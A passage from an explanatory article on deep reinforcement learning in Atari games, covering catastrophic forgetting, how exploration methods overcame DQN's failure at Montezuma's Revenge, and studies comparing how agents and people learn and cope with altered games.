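| Breakout | 203 | 309 | 173 |
| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,028 |
| Krull | 6,754 | 7,277 | 7,665 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 | 23,391 | 18,099 |
| Robotank | 21 | 17 | 18 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 36,070 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 15,409 |

Earlier training helped a lot in Star Gunner and Video Pinball, and it gave Breakout a much faster start. After 3 million frames of Breakout, the student that copied actions scored 216, compared with 29 for a network that started from random weights. Breakout and Video Pinball both require keeping a ball in play, as does Pong, which was one of the 13 games in the earlier training. That training did not help in Gopher, and it slowed learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game. Scores fluctuate a lot during training,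 so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, the gains seem to depend on how similar the new game is to the old ones.

A network that reuses its weights to learn a new game loses its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new game changes the same weights that play Pong well, and nothing in the new game's loss penalizes the network for getting worse at Pong. Mixing examples from all the games prevents this, but it requires keeping the old examples. DQN's replay memory holds about 18 hours of play, so after that long on a new game it contains nothing from the old one.

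*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) measured this forgetting in a DQN-style agent that trained on ten games in random order, returning to the same games several times. The games came from a set of 19 that DQN could play at human level when trained on each one alone. Each game earned at most one point, for reaching that level, so the best possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game. The paper, which Hassabis co-wrote, called the lack of algorithms for learning tasks in sequence "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence".

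In an earlier DeepMind paper, *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) avoided forgetting by never changing the old weights. They trained one network, called a column, on the first game and then froze it. For the next game they added a column with random weights, and gave each of its layers extra connections from the layer below in every older column. The new column could use the old features where they helped and ignore them otherwise.

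They trained columns on up to three games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and then tested them on 12 others. They measured the average score over the whole of training, so learning faster counted as well as finishing higher. Compared with starting from scratch, the older columns helped in 8 of the 12 games and hurt in 2. With three older columns, the median improvement was 16%, a modest gain from three games' worth of experience. Retraining an old network on the new game gave a median improvement of 10%, but it destroyed the old skill.

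Progressive networks also grow with every game. The number of weights rises roughly with the square of the number of columns, though Rusu and colleagues found that the network used a shrinking share of them and suggested pruning the rest. The system has to be given the name of the game to pick the right column.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to keep one network of fixed size. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for the new game:

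L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², summed over every weight i

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss for the new game.
- θ*ᵢ is the value that weight i had after training on the old game.
- Fᵢ estimates how much the old game depends on that weight.
- λ sets how much the old game matters compared with the new one.

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter most to the old game. The agent learned several of the ten games this way, but it did not match ten separate DQNs. One reason was that the method underestimated how much some weights mattered. When the researchers changed weights that were estimated to have no effect on the old game, the score still fell.

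None of these Atari experiments tested a network on a game it had never trained on. Hessel and colleagues came closest with a separate set of 30 levels in a 3D environment, two of which had special versions for testing. The average score was 72.8% with those versions and 73.5% with the training versions. The network probably coped with the change, but new versions of two familiar levels are a much easier test than an unfamiliar game.

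## Why did the agent fail at Montezuma's Revenge, and what did it take to succeed?

DQN scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge mainly because it almost never reached a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. It also gave almost no weight to rewards half a minute away and saw only the last fifth of a second of play, which would have held it back later in the game. Within five years researchers found ways around all three problems. But the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the enlarged benchmark needed the equivalent of 41 years of play to do so on the last game.

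### The first room

Montezuma's Revenge is a game of ladders, traps and locked doors. Its first level has 24 rooms laid out as a pyramid, and the player starts near the top. The first room has a locked door in each upper corner and a key that opens either of them. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves that lead to the key:

1. Climb down a ladder.
2. Jump onto a pole.
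3. Jump from there onto a raised platform.
4. Climb down another ladder.
5. Walk left and jump over an enemy, a moving skull.
6. Climb a third ladder and take the key.

The player earns nothing until reaching the key. The key is worth 100 points and a door is worth 300, but the player has to make the same journey in reverse to reach the door, as *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

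### Almost no rewards to find

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent that has never scored can find its first reward only by luck. If a reward required one exact sequence of ten actions, and a player picked each action at random from the joystick's 18, the chance of getting all ten right would be 1 in 18^10, or about 1 in 3.6 trillion. At 15 decisions a second, the player would need about 75,000 years on average to succeed. DQN's 50 million decisions would allow five million attempts, giving it about a 1 in 700,000 chance of succeeding even once.

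Random play is much more likely to reach the key in the real game, because many different sequences lead to it. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen estimate that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps. At that rate, a player moving at random throughout DQN's training would reach the key about 100 times.

But once epsilon has fallen to 0.1, nine moves in ten follow the network's estimates, and without any reward to learn from, those estimates are no guide to which action is better. If they happen to rank "left" highest, the player can spend most of the game pressed against a wall. Even if the agent finds a reward by chance, it learns little, because replaying that experience gives the network only about eight small corrections, which directly affect only the last decision before the reward.

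This explanation is incomplete, though. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) wrote that the early agents' trouble was "not necessarily a failure of exploration", because a random player occasionally finds the key and even leaves the room every few million steps. Their agent averaged 2,497 points without any special exploration method. It played about ten times as much as DQN, using 128 parallel copies of the game, and gave much more weight to distant rewards.

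### A horizon of a few seconds

DQN's discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward 30 seconds away, or 450 decisions, worth about 1% of an immediate one. Later agents used higher factors, and the difference is large:

| Discount factor | Reward 10 seconds away | 30 seconds away | 2 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (DQN) | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 86% | 64% | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 96% | 84% |

At 1%, the right move and the wrong move have nearly the same value, and ordinary errors in the network's estimates can easily hide the difference. In the DeepMind paper *Observe and Look Further* (2018), Pohlen, Piot and colleagues note that rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart. When Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999, their agent did much better.

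DeepMind could not simply have chosen a discount factor of 0.999 in 2015, because a higher factor brings the values of successive screens closer together, which makes the problem of moving targets worse. Pohlen and colleagues made 0.999 work by adding a penalty to the loss for updates that change the next screen's estimated value.

DQN's training also counted a lost life as the end of the game, which shortened the agent's horizon even further. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who dies returns to the room's entrance and keeps the key. According to *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017), a player can therefore leave the first room by taking the key and then dying on purpose. DQN could never learn this because its training ignored anything good that came after a death. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a different kind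 of agent, which averaged 143 points with this rule and 1,127 without it.

### Four frames of memory

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) pointed out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that DQN cannot master any game that requires it to remember something from more than four screens ago. They replaced the network's layer of 512 units with a recurrent layer, which carries a summary of the past from one decision to the next, and gave the network a single frame at a time.

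The new agent did about as well as DQN on average over nine games. This was expected, because Hausknecht and Stone found no game among DeepMind's 49 that needed more than four frames. The experiment was also a weak test of long-term memory, since they trained the recurrent layer on stretches of only ten decisions, or two-thirds of a second.

Burda and colleagues point out that the screen in Montezuma's Revenge shows how many keys the player holds, but not which doors are already open or how many keys the player has used. Their recurrent agent did worse than one without memory at a discount factor of 0.99, and better at 0.999. Memory seems to help only when the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards for the past to matter. A lack of memory can't explain DQN's score of zero, because everything a player needs in the first room is visible on the screen.

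### The other weak games

Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. Random moves are enough for games like Space Invaders. Among the harder games, they separated those with frequent rewards from those with sparse ones. Their classification helps to explain the other games near the bottom of the 2015 chart, but each seems to have a different main cause:

- **Private Eye** (3% of the human tester's score) fits the sparse reward explanation best. Burda and colleagues' agent averaged 105 points without an exploration bonus and 8,666 with one, though the average human scored 69,571.
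- **Gravitar** (below 10%) is also on the sparse list, but the same agent without a bonus scored 3,426, slightly more than the average human. It had a longer horizon, a recurrent memory and far more play than DQN, and one or more of these must have made the difference.
- **Frostbite** (6%) gives frequent rewards. The player crosses moving icebergs until there is enough ice for an igloo, then has to enter it to reach the next level. An agent that never discovers the igloo is stuck on the first level. Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent agent discovered it and scored 2,875, compared with 519 for their copy of DQN. Memory may not be the reason, because the 2021 rerun of ordinary DQN also did far better than the original.
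- **Ms. Pac-Man** (13%) doesn't fit any of the three causes well. Pellets provide constant rewards, and recurrence did not help. Reward clipping, which made a ghost worth no more than a pellet, is a better explanation.

### What people made of the failure at the time

Mnih told reporters that starting from random key presses fails in some games. This was closer to the immediate cause than the explanation in the *Nature* paper, where he and his colleagues blamed the game's need for long-term planning. Planning matters later in the level, but an agent that has never scored has no goal to plan for.

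Engadget's *Google DeepMind AI learns to play 'Montezuma's Revenge'*, an article about Bellemare and colleagues' work, also said that the game was too complicated for DeepMind's earlier technique and that an AI struggles to plan for the traps ahead. It reported that the new agent beat the first room in four tries, which makes the learning sound much faster than it was. The agent's progress through the level took 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of continuous play.

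### Rewarding the agent for finding something new

Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent a second source of reward, for reaching screens it had rarely seen. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation because the reward comes from the agent's own program rather than the game. In a small problem, the program could count its visits to each situation and give less reward for familiar ones. But almost every Atari screen is slightly different, so nearly all the counts would be zero or one.

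Their solution was a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar. A simple model learns to predict each pixel of a shrunken grey screen from its neighbours, and so gives every screen a probability. The program notes this probability, ρ, then shows the model the screen once more and notes the new one, ρ′. If N is the number of earlier sightings out of n screens, the two probabilities should be N/n and (N+1)/(n+1). Solving for N gives:

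N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose one extra look raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.0297. The formula gives N = 2, so the screen is still fairly new. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.2079, N is about 20. The bonus shrinks as N grows:

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

A completely new screen earns a bonus of 0.5, half the clipped reward for scoring in the game. The bonus falls to 0.05 after the screen has been seen once and to 0.005 after it has been seen 100 times. The agent therefore has a reason to climb down the first ladder, which scores no points, and to move on once the ladder is familiar.

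They added this bonus to Double DQN. After 50 million frames, a quarter of DQN's training, the agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues mixed the total reward that the agent went on to collect into each training target, so a distant reward could directly affect the estimated value of earlier decisions instead of being passed back one decision at a time. With the bonus alone, the agent still explored more, but its value estimates soon became unreliable and its score fell.

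*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another way to provide rewards along the route. Its agent set itself goals, such as reaching the middle ladder or the key, and earned an internal reward for each. It gradually learned to take the key and open a door, scoring about 400 points a game.

Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation, replaced the pixel model with a simpler setup of two networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it always gives the same arbitrary output for a given screen. The second learns to predict those outputs on the screens the agent encounters. Its predictions become accurate for familiar screens but stay poor for unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error serves as the bonus.

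The fixed network avoids a known problem. If the bonus came from failing to predict the next screen, an agent could earn it forever by watching random noise, like static on a television. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge when they used sticky actions, the randomly repeated actions that Machado and colleagues recommended. An agent rewarded for poor predictions of the next screen learned to hover between two rooms, because it could never tell whether its next step would take it across.

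With random network distillation, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human. Its best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even when the agent received no game score, it found more than half of the rooms.

The agent rarely finished the level because seeking novelty was not enough to solve its key puzzle. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to leave two easy doors shut, giving up their points, to save keys for the end. Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it also kept jumping back and forth over the skull, possibly because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so still earned a bonus.

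### Learning from human play

Pohlen and colleagues avoided most of the search by showing the agent how a person plays. A quarter of each training batch came from an expert's games, and the loss penalized the agent for ranking other actions above the expert's. They also used a discount factor of 0.999 and shrank large values so that they didn't need to clip rewards. Their agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. It scored 29,384 on Montezuma's Revenge and was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to finish the game's first level.

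Salimans and Chen needed only one recording, a 15-minute game in which a person scored 71,500 points. They started the agent just before the recording's end, where a few good moves were enough to match the person's score. When at least 20% of the agent's parallel copies managed this, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, so the agent always had a short, easy stretch to learn before reaching one it already knew. In the first room, for example, it began in front of the key, then halfway up the ladder, then before the skull.

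They explain the benefit with a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where one of two actions is right at each step and the other is fatal. Random play needs about 2^N attempts to cross N steps, or roughly a million for 20 steps. Working backward takes a number of steps that grows with N², or about 400 in the same example. Their agent scored 74,500 points at Montezuma's Revenge, more than the person who made the recording, after two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors.

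However, the skill was fragile, and the average score fell to about 10,000 with sticky actions. The method also worked much less well at Gravitar and Pitfall.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that novelty bonuses leave two problems unsolved. An agent can lose track of a promising place, because the bonus there runs out before it has explored everything beyond. It can also fail to get back, because the random moves that help it explore also make it fall off ladders on the way. Their method, which they first published as *Go-Explore* (2019), keeps a record of places and separates returning from exploring:

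1. Shrink each screen to a coarse image, so that similar screens count as one place, called a cell.
2. Choose a cell from the archive, preferring promising ones.
3. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
4. Take 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the moves that led there, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

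This search produces lists of moves, which would fail as soon as anything in the game changed. The researchers later trained a network on the best lists, using Salimans and Chen's backward method with sticky actions. The resulting agent averaged 43,791 points at Montezuma's Revenge and 95,756 at Private Eye. At Pitfall, where earlier agents tested with sticky actions had scored nothing, it scored 6,954, slightly more than the average human.

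Ecoffet and colleagues then told the program to define a place in Montezuma's Revenge by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys in hand. The average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

### Agent57

DeepMind's Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games with one set of hyperparameters. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57* that earlier agents could have very high average scores and still fail completely at a few games. For example, MuZero, another DeepMind agent, scored 27,469% of the human level at Beam Rider but no better than random play at Venture.

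Agent57 combined remedies for all three of DQN's limits:

- For sparse rewards, it had two novelty bonuses, one that resets with every game and one that fades over the whole of training.
- For the short horizon, it learned 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, each with its own weight on the bonus. A controller tracked which policies had recently scored best in the game at hand and used them more often.
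- For memory, it had a recurrent network, which it trained on stretches of 160 decisions, or nearly 11 seconds.

The controller matters because no single setting suits every game. A fixed discount of 0.9999 was enough to beat the human at Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a penalty for every missed gate. But the same setting made learning very unstable across all the games.

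A novelty bonus can also hurt an agent's performance. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a small room in which picking up a coin earns a point and ends the game. An agent earns a larger novelty bonus by avoiding the coin and exploring the room, and when one network learned to seek both points and novelty, it struggled to collect the coin at all. Surround poses a similar problem, and Agent57's predecessor played it about as badly as a random player. Agent57 used separate networks for the score and the bonus, and it scored nearly the maximum at Surround.

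Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of play. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were among the six that took longer. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, nearly 400 times as many as DQN trained on.

### Did the remedies solve the problem or avoid it?

A reasonable objection is that some of these agents had help that DQN did not. Someone who records a successful game has already done the exploring, and an agent in the real world cannot jump back to a saved moment. Burda and colleagues add that the agents trained on demonstrations did not use sticky actions, so they may have partly memorised the correct moves. The methods compare as follows:

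| Method | Average score at Montezuma's Revenge | Help beyond the screen and score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 0 | The number of lives left |
| Pseudo-counts, 2016 | 3,439 | None |
| Human games and a longer horizon, 2018 | 29,384 | Expert's recordings |
| Backward training, 2018 | 74,500 (about 10,000 with sticky actions) | One recording and emulator resets |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 | None |
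| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Emulator resets |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | Emulator resets, and detectors for rooms, positions and keys |
| Go-Explore without resets | 97,728 | The same detectors |
| Average human | 4,753 | |

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers already train most ambitious agents in simulators, and that any simulator can save and restore its state. Their finished agent needs no resets when it plays. They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf and was rewarded only for success. A standard method earned nothing in a billion frames, while the network trained on Go-Explore's routes succeeded 99% of the time.

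Their better reply is the version in the table that learns to travel back to each cell and never resets the emulator. It still scored 20 times as much as the average human, so Go-Explore's success does not depend on resets. But it relied on the hand-written detectors, which are the kind of game-specific knowledge that DQN was supposed to do without.

Agent57 used neither resets nor demonstrations, but Ecoffet and colleagues object that DeepMind tested it under easier conditions, with random idle steps at the start of each game instead of sticky actions. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reported superhuman scores on ten of the hardest exploration games, and *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reported them on eight, but both used the same easier test. Random network distillation scored lower but remains important evidence because it beat the average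 human at Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and without resets, demonstrations or knowledge of the game.

### Was the failure fundamental?

DQN's exploration rule, its discount factor, its memory and the amount it played held it back. Researchers could change all of these and keep its central idea, which was to learn Q-values with a neural network from stored experience. Bellemare and colleagues' agent and Agent57 were both still Q-learners with a replay memory.

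The failure was much closer to fundamental for an agent that learns from the score alone and explores by random moves. More play helps such an agent a little. Burda and colleagues' agent scored 2,497 points in two billion frames without an exploration bonus, but the same amount of play earned it zero at Venture and Pitfall. The time such an agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain of moves that leads to a reward. To get further, people had to supply another source of guidance, such as a reward for novelty, a recording of human play or an archive of places the agent had reached. Rewarding novelty suits these games particularly well because their designers usually put new points in new rooms.

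The amount of play needed has since fallen a great deal. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57. At Bowling, where the average human scores about 160, Agent57 had 34 points after a billion frames. MEME reached 262 after 200 million frames, the same amount of play DQN had in 2015.

Novelty bonuses have been slower to spread. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a simpler way to calculate them, but acknowledges that count-based exploration was still not the dominant approach in practice, seven years after it first got an agent through 15 rooms.

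## Did the trained agents learn and understand the games as people do?

DQN did not learn the games as people do, and what it learned was narrower than its scores suggested. It played each game for about 38 days, while DeepMind's human tester practised for about two hours. Later agents need only two hours of play to approach human scores on many games. But trained agents, including some much newer than DQN, still tend to fail after small changes to a game, even changes that make it easier.

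### Practice time at Frostbite

DQN practised each game for roughly 460 times as long as the tester did. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, used this gap in a broader argument that distinguished pattern recognition from model building. Pattern recognition finds which features of a situation go with a label or a high value, while model building works out what the objects are and how they affect each other, then uses that model to explain, predict and plan. Lake and colleagues thought that people mainly build models, and that infants already have some of the groundwork, such as expecting objects to be solid and to go on existing. In their view, DQN combined a powerful pattern recognizer with simple trial and error.

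Their main example was Frostbite, the game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across ice floes. These are the scores they compared:

| Player | Practice | Share of the professional tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 924 hours | Less than 10% |
| DQN with smarter replay | 2 hours | Less than 3.5% |
| DQN with smarter replay | 116 hours | 19% |
| DQN with smarter replay | 231 hours | 46% |
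| DQN with smarter replay | Full training | 83% |
| Tomer Ullman | About 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | At most 20 minutes | 155% |

The two people in the table helped write the paper, and each had watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They called the experiment informal, and it is weak evidence by itself because both players had a theory to support and the table compares their single best sessions with the tester's average. Frostbite was also one of DQN's five worst games.

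Their account of the early minutes of learning is more convincing. Frostbite gives points for every floe that adds to the igloo, so DQN can learn from the score to build it step by step. Without those points, DQN would have to move at random until it finished an igloo by accident. A person can see the igloo growing and guess what it is for.

### New goals in the same game

Lake and colleagues also considered giving a Frostbite player a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, finishing as close as possible to 300 points without going over, beating a friend only narrowly, touching every floe exactly once, or teaching the game to somebody else. A person who knows the game can attempt any of these straight away.

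A trained DQN cannot adapt to a new goal without more training, because each Q-value combines in one number what will happen after an action and how many points that is worth. If the goal changes, the worth of every outcome changes too, and the network has no separate prediction of what will happen from which to recalculate its Q-values. Even choosing the action with the lowest Q-value would not reliably produce the lowest score, because Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent will play well from the next decision onwards.

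Lake and colleagues concluded that a trained DQN network cannot pursue a new goal unless someone retrains it with a new reward. They ran no experiment on this, but the conclusion follows from DQN's design. They acknowledged that neural networks can learn several tasks, but pointed out that each new one takes substantial training or reconfiguration, whereas people need little or none.

### What people know before they start

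An obvious objection to the practice comparison is that people do not start from nothing. A 25-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 146,000 hours of experience, nearly 160 times as much as DQN gets in one game. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper made a similar point, that people and DQN are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this restated their own argument. People always bring earlier knowledge to a new problem, so a machine that learns like a person would have to as well.

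For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games that were new to them. The instructions mentioned only the arrow keys and the space bar. Players beat random play within a minute, and in three of the four games they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes. In all four, they took only a few minutes to pass the score that an improved Double DQN had reached after 115 hours. The paper's chart favors the players, however, because it shows each player's best score so far but the tester's average score.

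The researchers also changed what new players knew about Frostbite and compared the average scores in their first game:

| Condition | Players | Average first score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
| Birds, fish and other creatures blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Read the instruction manual first | 72 | 1,848 |
| Watched 86 seconds of another person's play | 72 | 1,144 |

Blurring the creatures in Frostbite made no significant difference to human players. Tsividis and colleagues suggested that recognizing a bird helps little because it could be food or a threat, and because the game's birds push the player around, which real birds cannot do. Reading the manual helped players a lot, even though it gave them nothing to imitate. This fits the idea that people build a model of the game's rules.

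Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, ran a more thorough test. They built a game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, enemies, a key and a door, and then redrew it in ways that hid particular clues. The layout and the shortest solution stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version:

| Version | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
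|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
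| All the visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players did worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects than when they couldn't tell what the objects were. The 20-minute figure probably understates how long people needed, because many gave up on that version and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing.

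Their learning agent was much less sensitive to the pictures. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unhelpful ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. The agent slowed down only when the platforms no longer looked alike, and then it learned at about half its usual speed. Dubey and colleagues thought this was because a convolutional network treats things that look alike as alike.

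Visual knowledge explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Hiding every visual clue made people about 11 times slower, while the agent in the smaller game needed over 1,000 times as many key presses as they did. Even without those clues, people still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, and that games have goals.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in empty space. A player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

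### Matching people after two hours

Researchers have since reduced the amount of practice that agents need. They often test agents on Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play, which is one five-hundredth of what DQN had. Its 26 games exclude those that require advanced exploration or memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), an agent from 2023, is one of the strongest on this test. It is still a Q-learner with a replay memory, but differs from DQN in several ways:

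- Its network has about 39 million weights, more than 20 times as many as DQN's.
- It updates the network up to eight times per decision, while DQN made one update for every four decisions.
- It regularly resets the convolutional layers, which helps to stop the network from fitting its small stock of experience too closely.
- It trains the network to predict its own internal description of future screens, which gives it something to learn from even when there is no reward.

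In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) ran BBF with two updates per decision to save computing time. Its human-normalized score was 0.84, measured as an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Their own agent, which averages the estimates of five BBF networks, scored 0.96 but needed about eight times as much computing. A single network of about the same total size scored only 0.72. They credited the original version of BBF, with eight updates per decision, with superhuman performance on the benchmark.

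The agents in *EfficientZero*, from 2021, and its successor instead learn to predict how the game will respond and use those predictions to plan. This is closer to the model building that Lake and colleagues recommended. BBF shows that an agent can also learn quickly without planning.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reported that its method surpassed human level in more games within two hours than any other method it compared.

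These results weaken the argument from speed. Lake and colleagues suggested the difference in learning curves might mean that people and DQN were acquiring different kinds of knowledge. But agents that build on DQN's method now get close to human scores with about the same amount of play, and they start each game without knowing what a key or a ladder is. People still learn much faster in the first few minutes, while the agents get far more out of each moment because they can train on it repeatedly. A system can evidently learn a game quickly without learning it as a person does, so speed alone is weak evidence about whether it understands the game.

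Building in human-like knowledge can make an agent less general. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes an agent that follows the approach Lake and colleagues favoured, building a theory of each game and planning with it. *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, on the Alignment Forum, includes the objection that the agent's designers hard-coded much of what it needed and tuned it to their own set of games, which would not be feasible for Atari. If so, the agent was much less general than DQN.

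Broad knowledge does not guarantee good play either. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, in 30-second stretches of play. Agents each trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where the benchmark included them.

### Small changes to the game

Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would have "devastating consequences" for a trained DQN. A year later, in *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), researchers at Vicarious led by Ken Kansky asked how far record scores showed a human-like understanding of a game's objectives. They built a system that learns rules of cause and effect between objects, and reported that it coped better than deep reinforcement learning agents with altered versions of Breakout.

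Also in 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues altered the picture rather than the rules, making tiny changes to the pixels that were calculated to mislead a trained network. The agents' scores fell sharply, although a person would hardly notice the difference. The result shows that the network's choices can depend on details that mean nothing to a human player. Random noise rarely has the same effect as these deliberate changes, so the experiment does not show what happens in ordinary play.

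In 2018 Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling tested DQN on other modes of the same Atari games, which were built into the original cartridges. It adapted poorly without further training. This is a sign of overfitting, where a system fits the examples it trained on so closely that it does badly on slightly different ones. But some of the new modes were harder, and that could explain part of its poor performance.

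### Pong with a lazy opponent

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out that explanation by making the games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. It offers more than 200 variations, most of which either simplify the game or change something that should not matter to a player.

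Pong gives the clearest example. The computer-controlled opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when it is below, so its paddle is always a good guide to the ball's height. A learning agent can position itself by watching the opponent's paddle, and during training this scores just as well as following the ball. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which the agent picks the right action but for a reason that holds only in the situations it trained on.

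To test for the shortcut, Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling toward the agent. The ball moved as before, so the change would not have hurt a player who was watching it. DQN went from winning by an average of 19 points to losing by an average of 15.

A common way to inspect a network is to map the parts of the screen that most influence the agent. Such maps would have missed this because they cannot show how the agent uses each object. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

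### How the agents and people compared

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. All had trained only on the original games, nearly all of them for 200 million frames, and none received any extra training on the variations. The tests used sticky actions, so the agents could not rely on memorised moves. The researchers measured each drop in relation to random play:

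change = ((altered score − random score in altered game) − (original score − random score)) / (original score − random score)

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. DQN's margin over random play fell by 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6.

They also asked people to play 15 of the games. Each participant had 10 to 15 minutes to learn the original game, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who took part, the analysis kept 128, leaving out those who quit, stopped trying or had technical problems. That is eight or nine people per game. Here are nine of the 15, with scores before and after the change:

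| Game | What changed | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stops while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
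| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

When the 15 games were altered, people improved in 13 and did worse only in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN lost more than 80% of its margin over random play in 13. DQN outscored the average participant in 14 of the original games but in only two of the altered ones, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

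Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. Two held up better than the rest:

- **SCoBots** had the smallest overall drop, 20%. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen and make decisions with a series of simple tests, called a decision tree. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But somebody has to set up the object detection for each game.
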